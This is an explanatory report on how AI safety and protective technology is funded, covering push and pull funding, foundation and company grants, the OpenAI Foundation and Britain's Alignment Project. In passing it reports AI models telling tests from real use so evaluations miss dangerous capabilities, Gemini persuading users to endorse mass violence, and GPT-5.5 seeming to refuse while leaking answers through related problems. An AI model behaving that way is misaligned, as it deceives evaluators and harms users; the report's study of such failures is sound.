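# Funding instruments for accelerating risk-reducing AI technology

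## Why protective AI technology is underfunded, and the two basic ways to pay for it

Risk-reducing technology is technology whose main effect is to prevent, detect or limit harm from artificial intelligence (AI) or from people misusing it. Governments, foundations and AI companies try to speed up its development with research grants, government programmes under one director, time-limited research organizations, prizes, promises to buy a product that does not yet exist, cheap access to AI systems, and investment. These instruments differ mostly in when the funder pays and who loses money if the work fails.

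All of them rest on differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a version in which governments also delay the dangerous technologies, but that requires coordination they may not achieve. Paying for protection doesn't require such coordination. IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) argues for this approach in the foreword to The Launch Sequence, its collection of project proposals, because AI that could help design a deadly virus could also run better pathogen monitoring, and a great deal may depend on which use comes first. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023)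 revisits an old objection from the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 essay on surviving technology. He thought the parts of technology were so intertwined that nobody could suppress one without halting progress altogether. This is a stronger objection to suppressing dangerous technologies than to speeding up protective ones, but funders still face a difficulty of their own, because research meant for safety can also make AI systems more powerful.

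This section concerns five kinds of protective technology. Alignment methods make an AI system do what its developers intend. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Verification tools establish what a system or a piece of software does. Formal verification is the strictest kind; a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof that, say, a power grid's control software meets its specification. IFP thought that formally verifying all critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive when it wrote, but expected better coding models to lower the cost. Cyber defence includes AI that finds flaws in software before attackers do. According to Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found more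 than a thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used software in under a month, some of them over twenty years old. Secure hardware includes chips with built-in monitoring, which would let an inspector check whether a developer had kept to agreed rules on large training runs. One candidate defence against engineered disease is far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne germs in occupied rooms.

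### Why markets supply too little of it

When a railway station operator installs a far-UVC lamp, it pays for the lamp, but the benefit goes to passengers and everyone they would otherwise have infected. The operator cannot bill most of these people, so it will buy fewer lamps than the benefits to them would justify. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, raise a similar problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes companies that deploy agents without verifying them, keep the gains, and leave the rest of society to bear the risk.

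Gan quantifies such a split using risk judgments from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development. In this scenario, an AI company raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety research from 5 percent to about 15 percent, diverting all of the increase from serving paying customers. The probability of a catastrophic loss of control over AI falls from 75 to 58 percent, and the customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have had during the dangerous period. Gan presents these figures as the consequences of one set of assumptions, not as estimates. But even with quite different numbers, the company and its customers would give something up, and everyone else would be safer without contributing anything.

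A second reason is that most of this technology is knowledge, which is cheap to copy. A company that spends $10 million on a better test for deceptive behaviour in AI models bears the whole cost, but competitors can use the test once it is published. Secrecy would protect the investment, but a safety method does the most good when every developer uses it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that these spillovers and high upfront fixed costs probably leave the world short of exploratory safety research, and that public grants remain essential for it. The argument is weaker for incremental work, such as adapting a known method to one company's product, because the company keeps most of the benefit.

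Buyers also often cannot tell good protection from bad. A hospital choosing between two security products will not see the attacks that either would have stopped. Experts struggle too. The Paris Peace Forum found no agreed standard for adequate evidence in tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so evaluations can miss dangerous capabilities. Buyers will not pay extra for quality they cannot see, so a careful seller has higher costs than a careless one but gets the same price.

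### What AI companies have reason to fund themselves

An obvious reply is that AI companies already want safe products, because unsafe ones lose customers. For some harms this is right. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that trains a large language model and several competing firms that build services on it, such as travel agencies with a customer chatbot. The chatbot might give bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency's reputation would suffer. Tsoy writes a firm's cost per unit of output as

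c = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of data in the model's safety training, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty from imperfect training, and β is how readily the model learns. More safety training lowers the cost, by less each time.

In this market a firm's profit rises when its own costs fall or when its rivals' costs rise. So each firm invests in safety partly to take sales from the others, and together they invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The company that trained the underlying model, however, may invest too little, because it recovers its safety spending only through the access fees it negotiates, which capture part of the value it has created.

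Tsoy limits the analysis to everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. The reply seems to hold only about that far, where accidents are frequent and visible and the firm that caused them pays for them. An engineered pandemic would be rare and hard to trace to any one AI model, and most of its victims would never have bought anything from the developer. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, so harm beyond that point adds nothing to its incentive. Even if firms invest more than is best for the industry's profits, that may not be enough for the public. Companies have made promises that go further. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the alignment of superhuman AI over four years, and twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Bengio and colleagues observe that most such measures remain voluntary.

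### How much money goes to safety

In July 2026 the Paris Peace Forum estimated that for every $400 spent each year on making AI more capable, about $1 of philanthropic money goes to AI safety and security research. It compared annual philanthropic giving of roughly $200 million with global investment in AI capabilities, which it took from Stanford University's *AI Index* and gave as hundreds of billions of dollars. These figures do not quite match the ratio, since 400 times $200 million is only $80 billion. With $200 billion of investment, the ratio would be one to a thousand. IFP had earlier estimated safety funding at roughly $100 million a year.

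The larger problem with the ratio is that it omits government money and everything the companies spend themselves. The nearest thing to a company account is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026. Drawing on Anthropic's figures, Gan puts safety at about 6 percent of the company's research computing in one week of that year. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure by the third quarter. If half of that went to research, as Gan assumes for a typical leading company, safety's 6 percent share would be about $1.2 billion a year, six times what all of philanthropy gives. This is a rough estimate based on a single week's share. It probably understates the effort, because safety research generally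 needs less computing power than training a leading model. Anthropic itself gives this caveat, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The ratio of one to four hundred is a better measure of the money available to researchers outside the AI companies, and for work that no AI company needs for its own products, such as far-UVC lamps. It is a poor measure of total effort. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reckons that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which also suggests that the field is small.

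Capability research needs expensive hardware and much safety research does not, so a lopsided ratio does not by itself prove that safety gets too little. An argument for a specific amount has to compare the money with the danger it removes, as the economist Chad Jones has tried to do. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports his finding that even an entirely selfish person should give up between 1 and 15 percent of their income for AI safety research. One percent of American national income is around $300 billion a year. The result depends on how far money can lower the risk, which nobody knows well, but actual spending is so far below the range that it should still increase even if Jones's estimate is ten times too high.

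### Push and pull

With push funding, a funder pays for work before anyone knows its result, as in a grant. With pull funding, a funder promises money but pays only if somebody delivers a stated result, as in a prize.

Suppose a team wants to build a tamper-proof monitor for AI chips. The project costs $10 million and has a one-in-four chance of success. A grant costs the funder $10 million whether or not the project succeeds. A pull funder must offer a reward large enough for the team to break even on average, which is $40 million, since ¼ × $40 million = $10 million. The funder has a one-in-four chance of paying it.

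| | If the project fails (3 in 4) | If it succeeds (1 in 4) | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant: funder pays | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Grant: team's gain or loss | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pull: funder pays | $0 | $40m | $10m |
| Pull: team's gain or loss | −$10m | +$30m | $0 |

Expected spending is the same, and so is the cost per success. A funder that backs many such projects with grants pays for four attempts on average, or $40 million, for each working monitor.

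Replacing the grant with the pull offer shifts the three-in-four chance of losing $10 million from the funder to the team. Few teams or investors will accept that gamble merely to break even. If they want an average return of 50 percent, the funder has to promise $60 million, which raises its expected spending to $15 million. Teams will also want more if they doubt the funder will pay. A team that sees a one-in-five chance of the funder backing out will want $50 million instead of $40 million to break even. A binding contract matters so much in pull funding because it reduces this doubt.

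Pull funding also shifts the choice of team from the funder to the teams themselves. A grant-maker has to pick a team and may pick badly. If the chosen team's real chance of success is one in twenty, $10 million grants cost an average of $200 million per success. A pull funder doesn't need to know which teams are good, because the same weak team would expect to collect only $2 million from a $40 million reward after spending $10 million, and so should not enter. Teams do overrate themselves, but under pull funding they do it with their own money. If two teams compete, each with an independent one-in-four chance, at least one succeeds seven times in sixteen. A single $40 million reward then pays out $17.5 million on average, which is less than their combined costs of $20 million. Attracting both takes a reward of about $46 million.

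A grant also provides the first $10 million up front, so it suits a university group or a new non-profit with no reserves. A pull offer pays nothing until the end, so it favours established companies and start-ups that can raise capital against the promised payment. The pull funder has to keep $40 million available for years, though it spends $10 million on average.

Finally, a pull funder needs a product specification, meaning written, testable conditions that a product must meet before the funder pays. Writing one is feasible for a far-UVC lamp, because a laboratory can measure how much airborne virus survives. It is easier still for formal verification, at least once people agree on what the software should do, because a computer checks the proof. It is very hard for alignment, because a model that can tell when it is being tested might pass and then behave differently in use. Pull funders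 therefore have the same trouble judging quality as private buyers, and they would be paying $40 million based on that test. A grant-maker can support work whose result nobody yet knows how to specify, but it has to trust the team, which has the money whether or not the work succeeds.

The main instruments divide as follows.

| Instrument | Kind | What releases the money |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Push | Approval of a proposal |
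| Government programme under a programme director, an expert with wide freedom to choose, redirect and stop projects | Push, in stages | The director's decision |
| Focused research organization (FRO), a time-limited non-profit that builds one tool, dataset or method as a public good | Push | A funder's decision to back the whole organization |
| Prize | Pull | A result that satisfies the judges or the test |
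| Advance market commitment (AMC), a binding promise to buy, or top up the price of, a set amount of a future product | Pull | Sale of a product that meets the specification |
| Subsidised AI access | Push, in kind | Acceptance of an applicant |
| Investment | Push, with a share of any profit | Purchase of a stake in a company |

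## Research grants from foundations and AI companies

Research grants are the simplest form of push funding. A foundation or company pays a team to do the work described in a proposal. Universities have relied on such grants for decades, and much of the independent research on AI safety now relies on them too.

### From call to payment

SecureBio, an American non-profit, tests AI models for biological risks and runs an early-warning system for epidemics. Several of the main funders have supported it, so its grants illustrate the usual steps.

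In late 2024 the AI Safety Fund, which is funded by AI companies and philanthropists, published calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. Applicants answer a call with a plan and a budget. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* is typical in asking who will do the work, when, where and how, and why this team should do it. OpenAI also advises applicants that a small project done well usually achieves more than a big one that spreads its effort too thinly.

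Reviewers then compare the proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund received more than 100 proposals and chose 11, which shared over $5 million. SecureBio, for example, received a grant to assess whether AI agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. Competition like this also takes up applicants' time, which no budget records. If 100 applicants each spent two weeks on a proposal, they spent about four working years in total, nearly nine-tenths of it on proposals that were rejected.

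After choosing a grant, a funder checks the applicant's finances and legal status and draws up an agreement. Sometimes one organization chooses the grant and another pays it. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, investigates applicants and recommends grants. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, pays for many of them. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* describes one example, a $3.43 million award in February 2025 to expand SecureBio's genetic sequencing and its research on early warning.

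SecureBio could spend that award only on the early-warning programme. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* describes a grant made three months earlier, of $4 million over three years, which SecureBio could use as it saw fit. With general support, a team can drop a failing project and start a better one without asking permission. The funder gives up some control and will find it harder to say afterwards what its money bought.

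Grantees typically report on their progress once a year, and the funder of a multi-year grant may hold back the next instalment until the report arrives. When a grant ends, the funder decides whether to renew it. Starting with a small grant limits the loss if a new group turns out badly. Open Philanthropy, for example, first gave $50,000 to Blueprint Biosecurity, a new non-profit working on pandemic prevention, and followed it with $900,000 in 2024. But a group that depends on repeated renewals has trouble offering anyone a long-term job.

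### Changing who decides, and how fast

When reviewers average their scores, a proposal that one expert thinks outstanding and another thinks worthless will lose to one that both find fairly good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a procedure meant to prevent this. Several recommenders read the same applications, and each draws a curve for every applicant showing how valuable the next dollar would be at each level of funding. Software then cycles through the recommenders, each time giving a small slice of the budget to the applicant for whom that recommender's curves show the next dollar doing the most good, given what each applicant has already received. The recommenders discuss the result and revise their curves, and the funders make the final decision.

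Suppose two recommenders have $400,000 to divide between two applicants, each of whom wants all of it. The first recommender values every dollar for a chip-monitoring project at 9 and every dollar for an evaluation project at 6. The second values them at 1 and 6. If they average their ratings, the evaluation project gets all the money, because it averages 6 and the chip-monitoring project averages 5. If they take turns allocating the money, each project gets $200,000. But the first recommender may be wrong about chip monitoring, in which case half the money has gone to a project that the second correctly thought nearly worthless.

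Regranting removes the committee. A funder gives individuals budgets, and they choose whom to support, while the funder checks only that each grant is legal and not plainly harmful. This helps reach people a central office would never hear of, such as a student with a good idea and no institution. The FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, used regranting on a large scale in 2022. Manifund, an American funding platform, runs a smaller programme in which regrantors publish their reasons. Favouritism is the obvious danger, because regrantors tend to fund people they know, and publishing reasons helps prevent it only if somebody reads them.

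Funders usually address the separate problem of delay by taking applications on a rolling basis and deciding quickly. The model is Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen and others set up in 2020 for Covid-19 research. Applying took about half an hour, and the programme aimed to decide within 48 hours. OpenAI adopted part of this approach for its cybersecurity programme, accepting applications at any time and awarding money or AI credits in increments of $10,000 from a $1 million fund. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit in San Francisco, also takes applications for small AI safety grants all year and reviews them in regular batches. Quick decisions suit small grants because a review thorough enough to prevent a mistaken $10,000 grant would cost almost as much as the grant.

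### The main funders before 2026

Coefficient Giving was for years the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In February 2025, under its old name, it opened a call for technical safety research in 21 areas and planned to spend about $40 million on it within five months. Applicants began with a statement of at most 300 words, so they would spend an afternoon rather than two weeks on a weak idea.

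The AI Safety Fund is the AI companies' main joint effort. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences (the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy) and two other foundations. Its total of just over $10 million is less than 1 percent of the roughly $1.2 billion that Anthropic alone may spend in a year on computing for safety research. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that the four companies founded, then took over the fund, including its grants to people who evaluate those companies' products. The Forum reserved the remaining money for narrowly defined projects on urgent bottlenecks.

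Smaller funders can act on short-lived opportunities. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes five grants worth $1.16 million. Some were timed to 2 August 2026, when the European Union's AI Office gained powers to enforce rules on advanced AI. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, received $500,000 to develop tests of whether models manipulate people, and Apart Research received $200,000 for a six-month task force on the same problem. The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000, and the American government's AI testing centre has adopted the coalition's common format for test results. Polling, press work and coordination among policy groups, which may be useful but are not technology, received about a third of the total.

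| Funder | Main source of its money | Recent grants |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna | About $40m planned for the 2025 technical call |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn | About $34m in 2025, most of it for AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m for 27 AI safety projects in early 2025 |
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and several philanthropies | Over $5m for 11 projects in 2025 |
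| Founders Pledge | Donations from entrepreneurs and others | $1.16m for AI in the first half of 2026 |

Adding these figures up would count some money twice, since Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn also paid into the AI Safety Fund. The funders also support some of the same grantees. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the AI Safety Fund among FAR.AI's principal backers. FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, open a technical governance division and train over 20 fellows annually.

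### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has far larger assets. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left it with about 26 percent of the company. The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

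The OpenAI Foundation's giving began slowly and had little to do with AI risk. The Foundation awarded about $41 million in 2025. Nearly all of that must be the $40.5 million that went to 208 community non-profits for purposes such as job training, AI literacy and mental health support for veterans, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

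The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for what it calls AI resilience, but has not said how it will divide the money or by when it will spend it. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), its chair, Taylor, announced a plan to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in those two fields, as well as in jobs and economic impact and in community programmes. A billion dollars is large compared with the roughly $200 million a year that all philanthropy together gave to AI safety, but it is only 0.6 percent of the Foundation's assets. The Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it is exempt from the US requirement to pay out about 5 percent of assets a year, which would be over $8 billion.

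Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the AI Resilience programme. In March it covered biosecurity, the safety of AI models, and children and young people. By June it had added cybersecurity. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, describes the four areas:

- In biosecurity the programme favours defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection.
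- In cybersecurity it concentrates on important organizations that cannot afford strong defences, because large companies can pay for their own.
- In model safety it supports independent testing, public infrastructure for checking that deployed models are safe, and alignment research.
- For young people it pays mainly for research on how AI affects their learning, relationships and development.

Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants under this programme and would name the recipients soon. In October, his June statement was still the newest item under AI Resilience on the Foundation's home page, although the Foundation had by then named the 163 recipients of its latest community fund.

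SecureBio has announced that it received $17.2 million for its detection work. It sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without choosing targets beforehand, so it can detect an engineered virus that nobody knew to look for. Within a year it intends to cut the time from sample to usable result from fourteen days to three, extend nasal swabbing to three more cities and greatly increase the amount of sequencing. In an outbreak that doubled every four days, a warning eleven days earlier would come when there were about a seventh as many infections. Most of the gain in speed should come from better transport, automation and data handling and require little new research, which makes the project a fairly low-risk one to fund.

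SecureBio received this grant without an open call. It first discussed its work in May 2025 with an OpenAI employee who later moved to the Foundation, and it was still waiting for an answer in April 2026. A long investigation is reasonable for a $17.2 million grant, but an organization without SecureBio's contacts might never have had that first conversation.

The Foundation seems to have reached its $1 billion early. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item from December 2026, puts its approved commitments at $1 billion in eight months, with several hundred million dollars already paid. Much of this money is unrelated to AI risk. The first life sciences grants, for Alzheimer's and other diseases, came to $100 million. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million for medical and biological datasets, and OpenAI Foundation's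 *Supporting Communities* (2026) puts the community fund at $50 million. If the AI Resilience grants have stayed near the June figure, they make up about an eighth of the $1 billion, and that eighth also has to cover the research on young people.

OpenAI the company makes grants separately, in much smaller amounts. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced 14 grants in August, mostly for work on economic and social policy. Scientific American reported that one went to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works against weapons of mass destruction, for an international system to share warnings about biological threats from AI.

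### What the grants have produced

Funders publish much more about the grants they make than about the results, and reviews of failed grants are especially rare. In one of the few systematic reviews, the outside researcher Nuño Sempere in 2021 evaluated 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund, a small fund for work on catastrophic risks, had made in 2018 and 2019. He judged that 11 had done at least as well as expected and 6 had done worse, and found too little information to judge the other 6. Those grants were small and many went to individuals, so they are weak evidence about a $17 million programme. But a failure rate of at least a quarter seems healthy for research, and a funder that never reported failures would either be taking very little risk or not be candid about its results.

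Fast Grants surveyed its recipients, and 64 percent of those who replied said their work would not have happened without the money. They had an incentive to say this, because Fast Grants might fund them again.

FAR.AI has the clearest result among the grantees here, a change to a widely used product. FAR.AI found that Google's model Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when someone put it directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge. This happened before the Founders Pledge grant, so the credit belongs to FAR.AI's earlier funders. Google might have found the flaw itself later, and nobody has measured how much harm the fix prevented.

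A funder can make later evaluation easier by agreeing on targets at the start. In a year, anyone will be able to check whether SecureBio gets its results in three days. FAR.AI's stated aim of three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028 will be harder to check, since people can disagree about what counts as a breakthrough. Alignment research probably cannot have targets as exact as SecureBio's, and a funder that insisted on them would steer researchers towards questions where results are easy to measure.

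### Are good projects scarcer than money?

Some AI safety funders have long claimed that good projects and people able to lead them are scarcer than money, and the OpenAI Foundation's billion dollars makes that claim more plausible. If they are right, more grants will mostly raise salaries or support weaker work, and funders should focus on finding founders.

OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Resources* suggests that strong grant applicants may be scarce. The duties include working out which organizations ought to exist and finding or developing the people to build them. A funder with many excellent applicants would have less reason to hire for this. FAR.AI's plans to double its research staff and train fellows also suggest that experienced researchers are hard to find.

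On the other side, the AI Safety Fund turned down about nine proposals in ten, and OpenAI chose its 14 policy projects from more than 400 applications. These rejection rates prove little by themselves, because the rejected proposals may have been poor. OpenAI's statement about its contribution to the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the British government, is better evidence. The company said its money would let the fund support more projects that had already passed review (Business Today, 2026), which means reviewers had approved more good projects than the fund could pay for.

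SecureBio's laboratory had the staff, method and building to process more than 80 samples a week. It ran well below that capacity because it could not afford enough flow cells, the disposable cartridges that sequencing machines use.

The claim therefore looks right for only some technologies. Money is still the constraint when a working system needs to grow, as in pathogen detection, but a larger budget doesn't supply a founder for an organization that nobody has started yet.

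Funders are also short of staff to give the money away. In August the OpenAI Foundation described its team as still small and was hiring for more than 20 roles, including a head of grant operations. Suppose one programme officer can properly investigate 20 grants a year. Spending $1 billion in a year would then take 100 officers if the average grant is $500,000, but only five if it is $10 million. A rich funder with few staff will therefore be drawn to large grants for established organizations, and a new group may find its first $50,000 no easier to get than before. Regranting is one way to address this, since it adds decision-makers without adding staff.

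### Depending on AI companies' wealth

Most of this money comes from people and institutions with a financial interest in AI. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is almost entirely OpenAI equity. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Schmidt took part. So all four of FAR.AI's funders in the table above have some link to the AI industry. The link will probably grow stronger, because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth and its employees have pledged shares too. Some employees already donate to SecureBio, which evaluates Anthropic's models.

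One worry about grants tied to AI companies is that a researcher who hopes for money from the OpenAI Foundation may go easier on OpenAI. SecureBio, which received a grant from the Foundation, has taken precautions against this. The money can be spent only on detection, and a separate AI team with its own leadership and budget evaluates models. The grant places no limits on what any part of SecureBio may research, publish or say.

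The arrangement has had one real test. In April 2026, while the grant was pending and the team had most to lose, SecureBio's AI team published an assessment of OpenAI's model GPT-5.5. On several tests, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave away much of the answer by solving a closely related problem. Publishing this then is good evidence that nobody bought the team's silence, but it cannot rule out a gradual shift towards more lenient judgments, which would be hard to notice even from inside the team. OpenAI also covered SecureBio's costs for the assessment, which is a closer tie than the grant. AI companies commonly pay for evaluations of their own models.

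Safeguards on the funder's side are weaker. The OpenAI Foundation describes itself as a separate non-profit that operates independently, but Bret Taylor chairs both its board and the company's. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a respected researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. His appointment may well make the company more careful, but it does little for grantees who fear losing money if they criticize the company, because the committee's job is to supervise OpenAI's safety practices, not to protect grantees. The Foundation also plans to give some grantees AI access instead of cash, and is recruiting someone to arrange part of that access with OpenAI, so critics of the company might come to depend on it for their tools as well as their money.

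The other reason for worry is that share prices can fall. The FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022 when FTX went bankrupt, and people who had counted on its grants never received them. The OpenAI Foundation's holdings could lose 85 percent of their end-2025 value and still cover the $25 billion, provided the foundation could find buyers for the shares. Smaller donors with most of their wealth in one company are less protected against a fall in its share price.

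One advantage of holding a safety endowment in AI shares is that they will probably rise if AI advances quickly, providing more money for protection when the danger is greater. This hedge fails if a serious accident sends AI shares down, since budgets would then shrink just as the need for protection became obvious. A funder can reduce that risk by selling some shares early or paying several years of a grant in advance.

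## Government grants for AI safety research

Governments fund grants from taxes, so their grant funding does not fall with AI share prices, as a foundation's might. It depends instead on elections, annual budgets and subsidy law.

A government can offer more than money. Its staff may have tested AI models before release, or read intelligence on how hostile states try to steal them. They can steer researchers towards the weaknesses that matter, even if they cannot publish what they know. A government can also bring rival companies and foreign states into one fund, and it can in principle afford larger and longer awards than most foundations. Britain's Alignment Project, the clearest example so far, has made good use of the government's expertise and contacts but has kept its awards fairly small and short.

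### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced AI models and employs more than 100 technical staff. In July 2025 it opened the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported initial funding of about $20 million. The first backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which supplies computing power.

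By February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and others had joined, and the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of at most £450,000 per project. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects.

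The AI Security Institute published a research agenda before taking applications. The goals in its *Our priority research areas* are to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that do not try. The agenda lists questions by academic discipline, so that a mathematician or an economist can go straight to the problems that suit them. In learning theory, for example, the question is why a model that did well in training may act unsafely in a different setting, and what in the training process could prevent it. Another part of the agenda, *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, calls for tests of AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge because they lack the expertise, time or money. According to *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the institute deliberately chose areas that it thought AI safety researchers were underrating. This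 is a sensible choice for a fund that wants to pay for work nobody else would, though it goes against the judgment of the people who know the field best.

### How the institute chose the projects

Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 of these from 42 countries and invited 101 applicants to write full proposals. Each of the 101 worked for about a month with a research sponsor, a member of the institute's staff who helped improve the plan and budget. Expert reviewers who had not acted as sponsors then assessed the proposals, and a selection board made the decisions.

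About one applicant in thirteen won a grant, but the two-stage process reduced the time spent on unsuccessful applications. If a short application takes two days and a full one takes three weeks, applicants spent about 3,100 working days in total, compared with 12,000 if all 800 had written full proposals. Rejected applicants received no individual feedback, however, so they learned little from applying.

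Every proposal had to meet five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether somebody could use the result) and team capacity. Such a rule protects public money from obvious mistakes, but it also works against the divisive proposals that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure is designed to rescue.

The UK government's *The Alignment Project* was quick by government standards. It planned to make its last funding decisions in November 2025, less than four months after applications opened. The public announcement came three months after those decisions, though applicants may have heard sooner. SecureBio waited much longer for an answer from the OpenAI Foundation.

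Three of the winning projects give an idea of the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should leave it with fewer reasons to deceive anyone.
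- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. One of their subjects is memory. Developers can make an AI system forget, which they cannot do to an employee, and this may offer new ways to control its behaviour.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. With current optimisers it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions the model will settle on. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, so developers might be able to predict the outcome and steer training towards safer models.

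The grant to the economists is probably the best example of the fund's value. They could have found money for other research, and may be working on alignment because of the grant. LawZero already existed to build Scientist AI and would probably have continued without the grant, perhaps more slowly. The Stanford project will also test whether a technical change makes training faster and improves performance, so it could help make AI more powerful as well as more predictable.

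It is too early to judge the research itself. The institute recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, so many will still be running in 2027.

### Company money in a public fund

Researchers funded by OpenAI through the Alignment Project deal mainly with the institute, and OpenAI does not run the competition. This should ease concerns about grantees' independence but does not remove them, because the fund's rules allow some backers to score applications using additional methods of their own.

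Some of the fund's advisers also have personal connections to grantees or AI companies. Bengio sits on the advisory board, and his non-profit received a grant. Another adviser, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, is on OpenAI's board. The advisers guide the fund's research direction, while the selection board awards the money. The rules require reviewers to take conflicts of interest into account. Because the field has so few senior people, a board with no such connections would probably have less expertise.

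The institute depends on the companies for access to their models as well as for money. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to demand this access. They warn that the access, which rests on the companies' goodwill, has been under threat. If it ended, the institute's staff would also have less to teach the researchers they advise.

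Tom Quinn, a technology reporter, questioned whether safety funding of this kind can keep pace with the industry's growth. The fund has £27 million (about $36 million). By the estimate given earlier, Anthropic may spend roughly that much on computing for safety research in eleven days. The fund cannot match companies' spending, so its money matters most where they do little, such as in theoretical work by academics who will publish their findings.

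### What public money costs a grantee

The fund's rules for applicants, in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), show that a government grant differs from a foundation grant mainly in the timing of payment. The institute pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on agreed milestones. If a team spends £450,000 evenly over a year and each payment arrives a month after the end of the month it covers, the team has to find about £75,000 from its own funds before the first payment. A university can do this easily, but a new non-profit may not be able to. For such groups, payment in arrears removes part of the advantage of push funding. The institute will consider one advance payment, but only in exceptional cases.

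Under subsidy law, an organization that sells goods or services may also be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain British public grants over three fiscal years. Universities and charities are generally exempt, so the limit matters little for alignment theory but much more for cyber defence or secure chips, where a start-up may be the natural developer. To address this, the Alignment Project offers companies venture capital from its private backers in exchange for a stake in the business.

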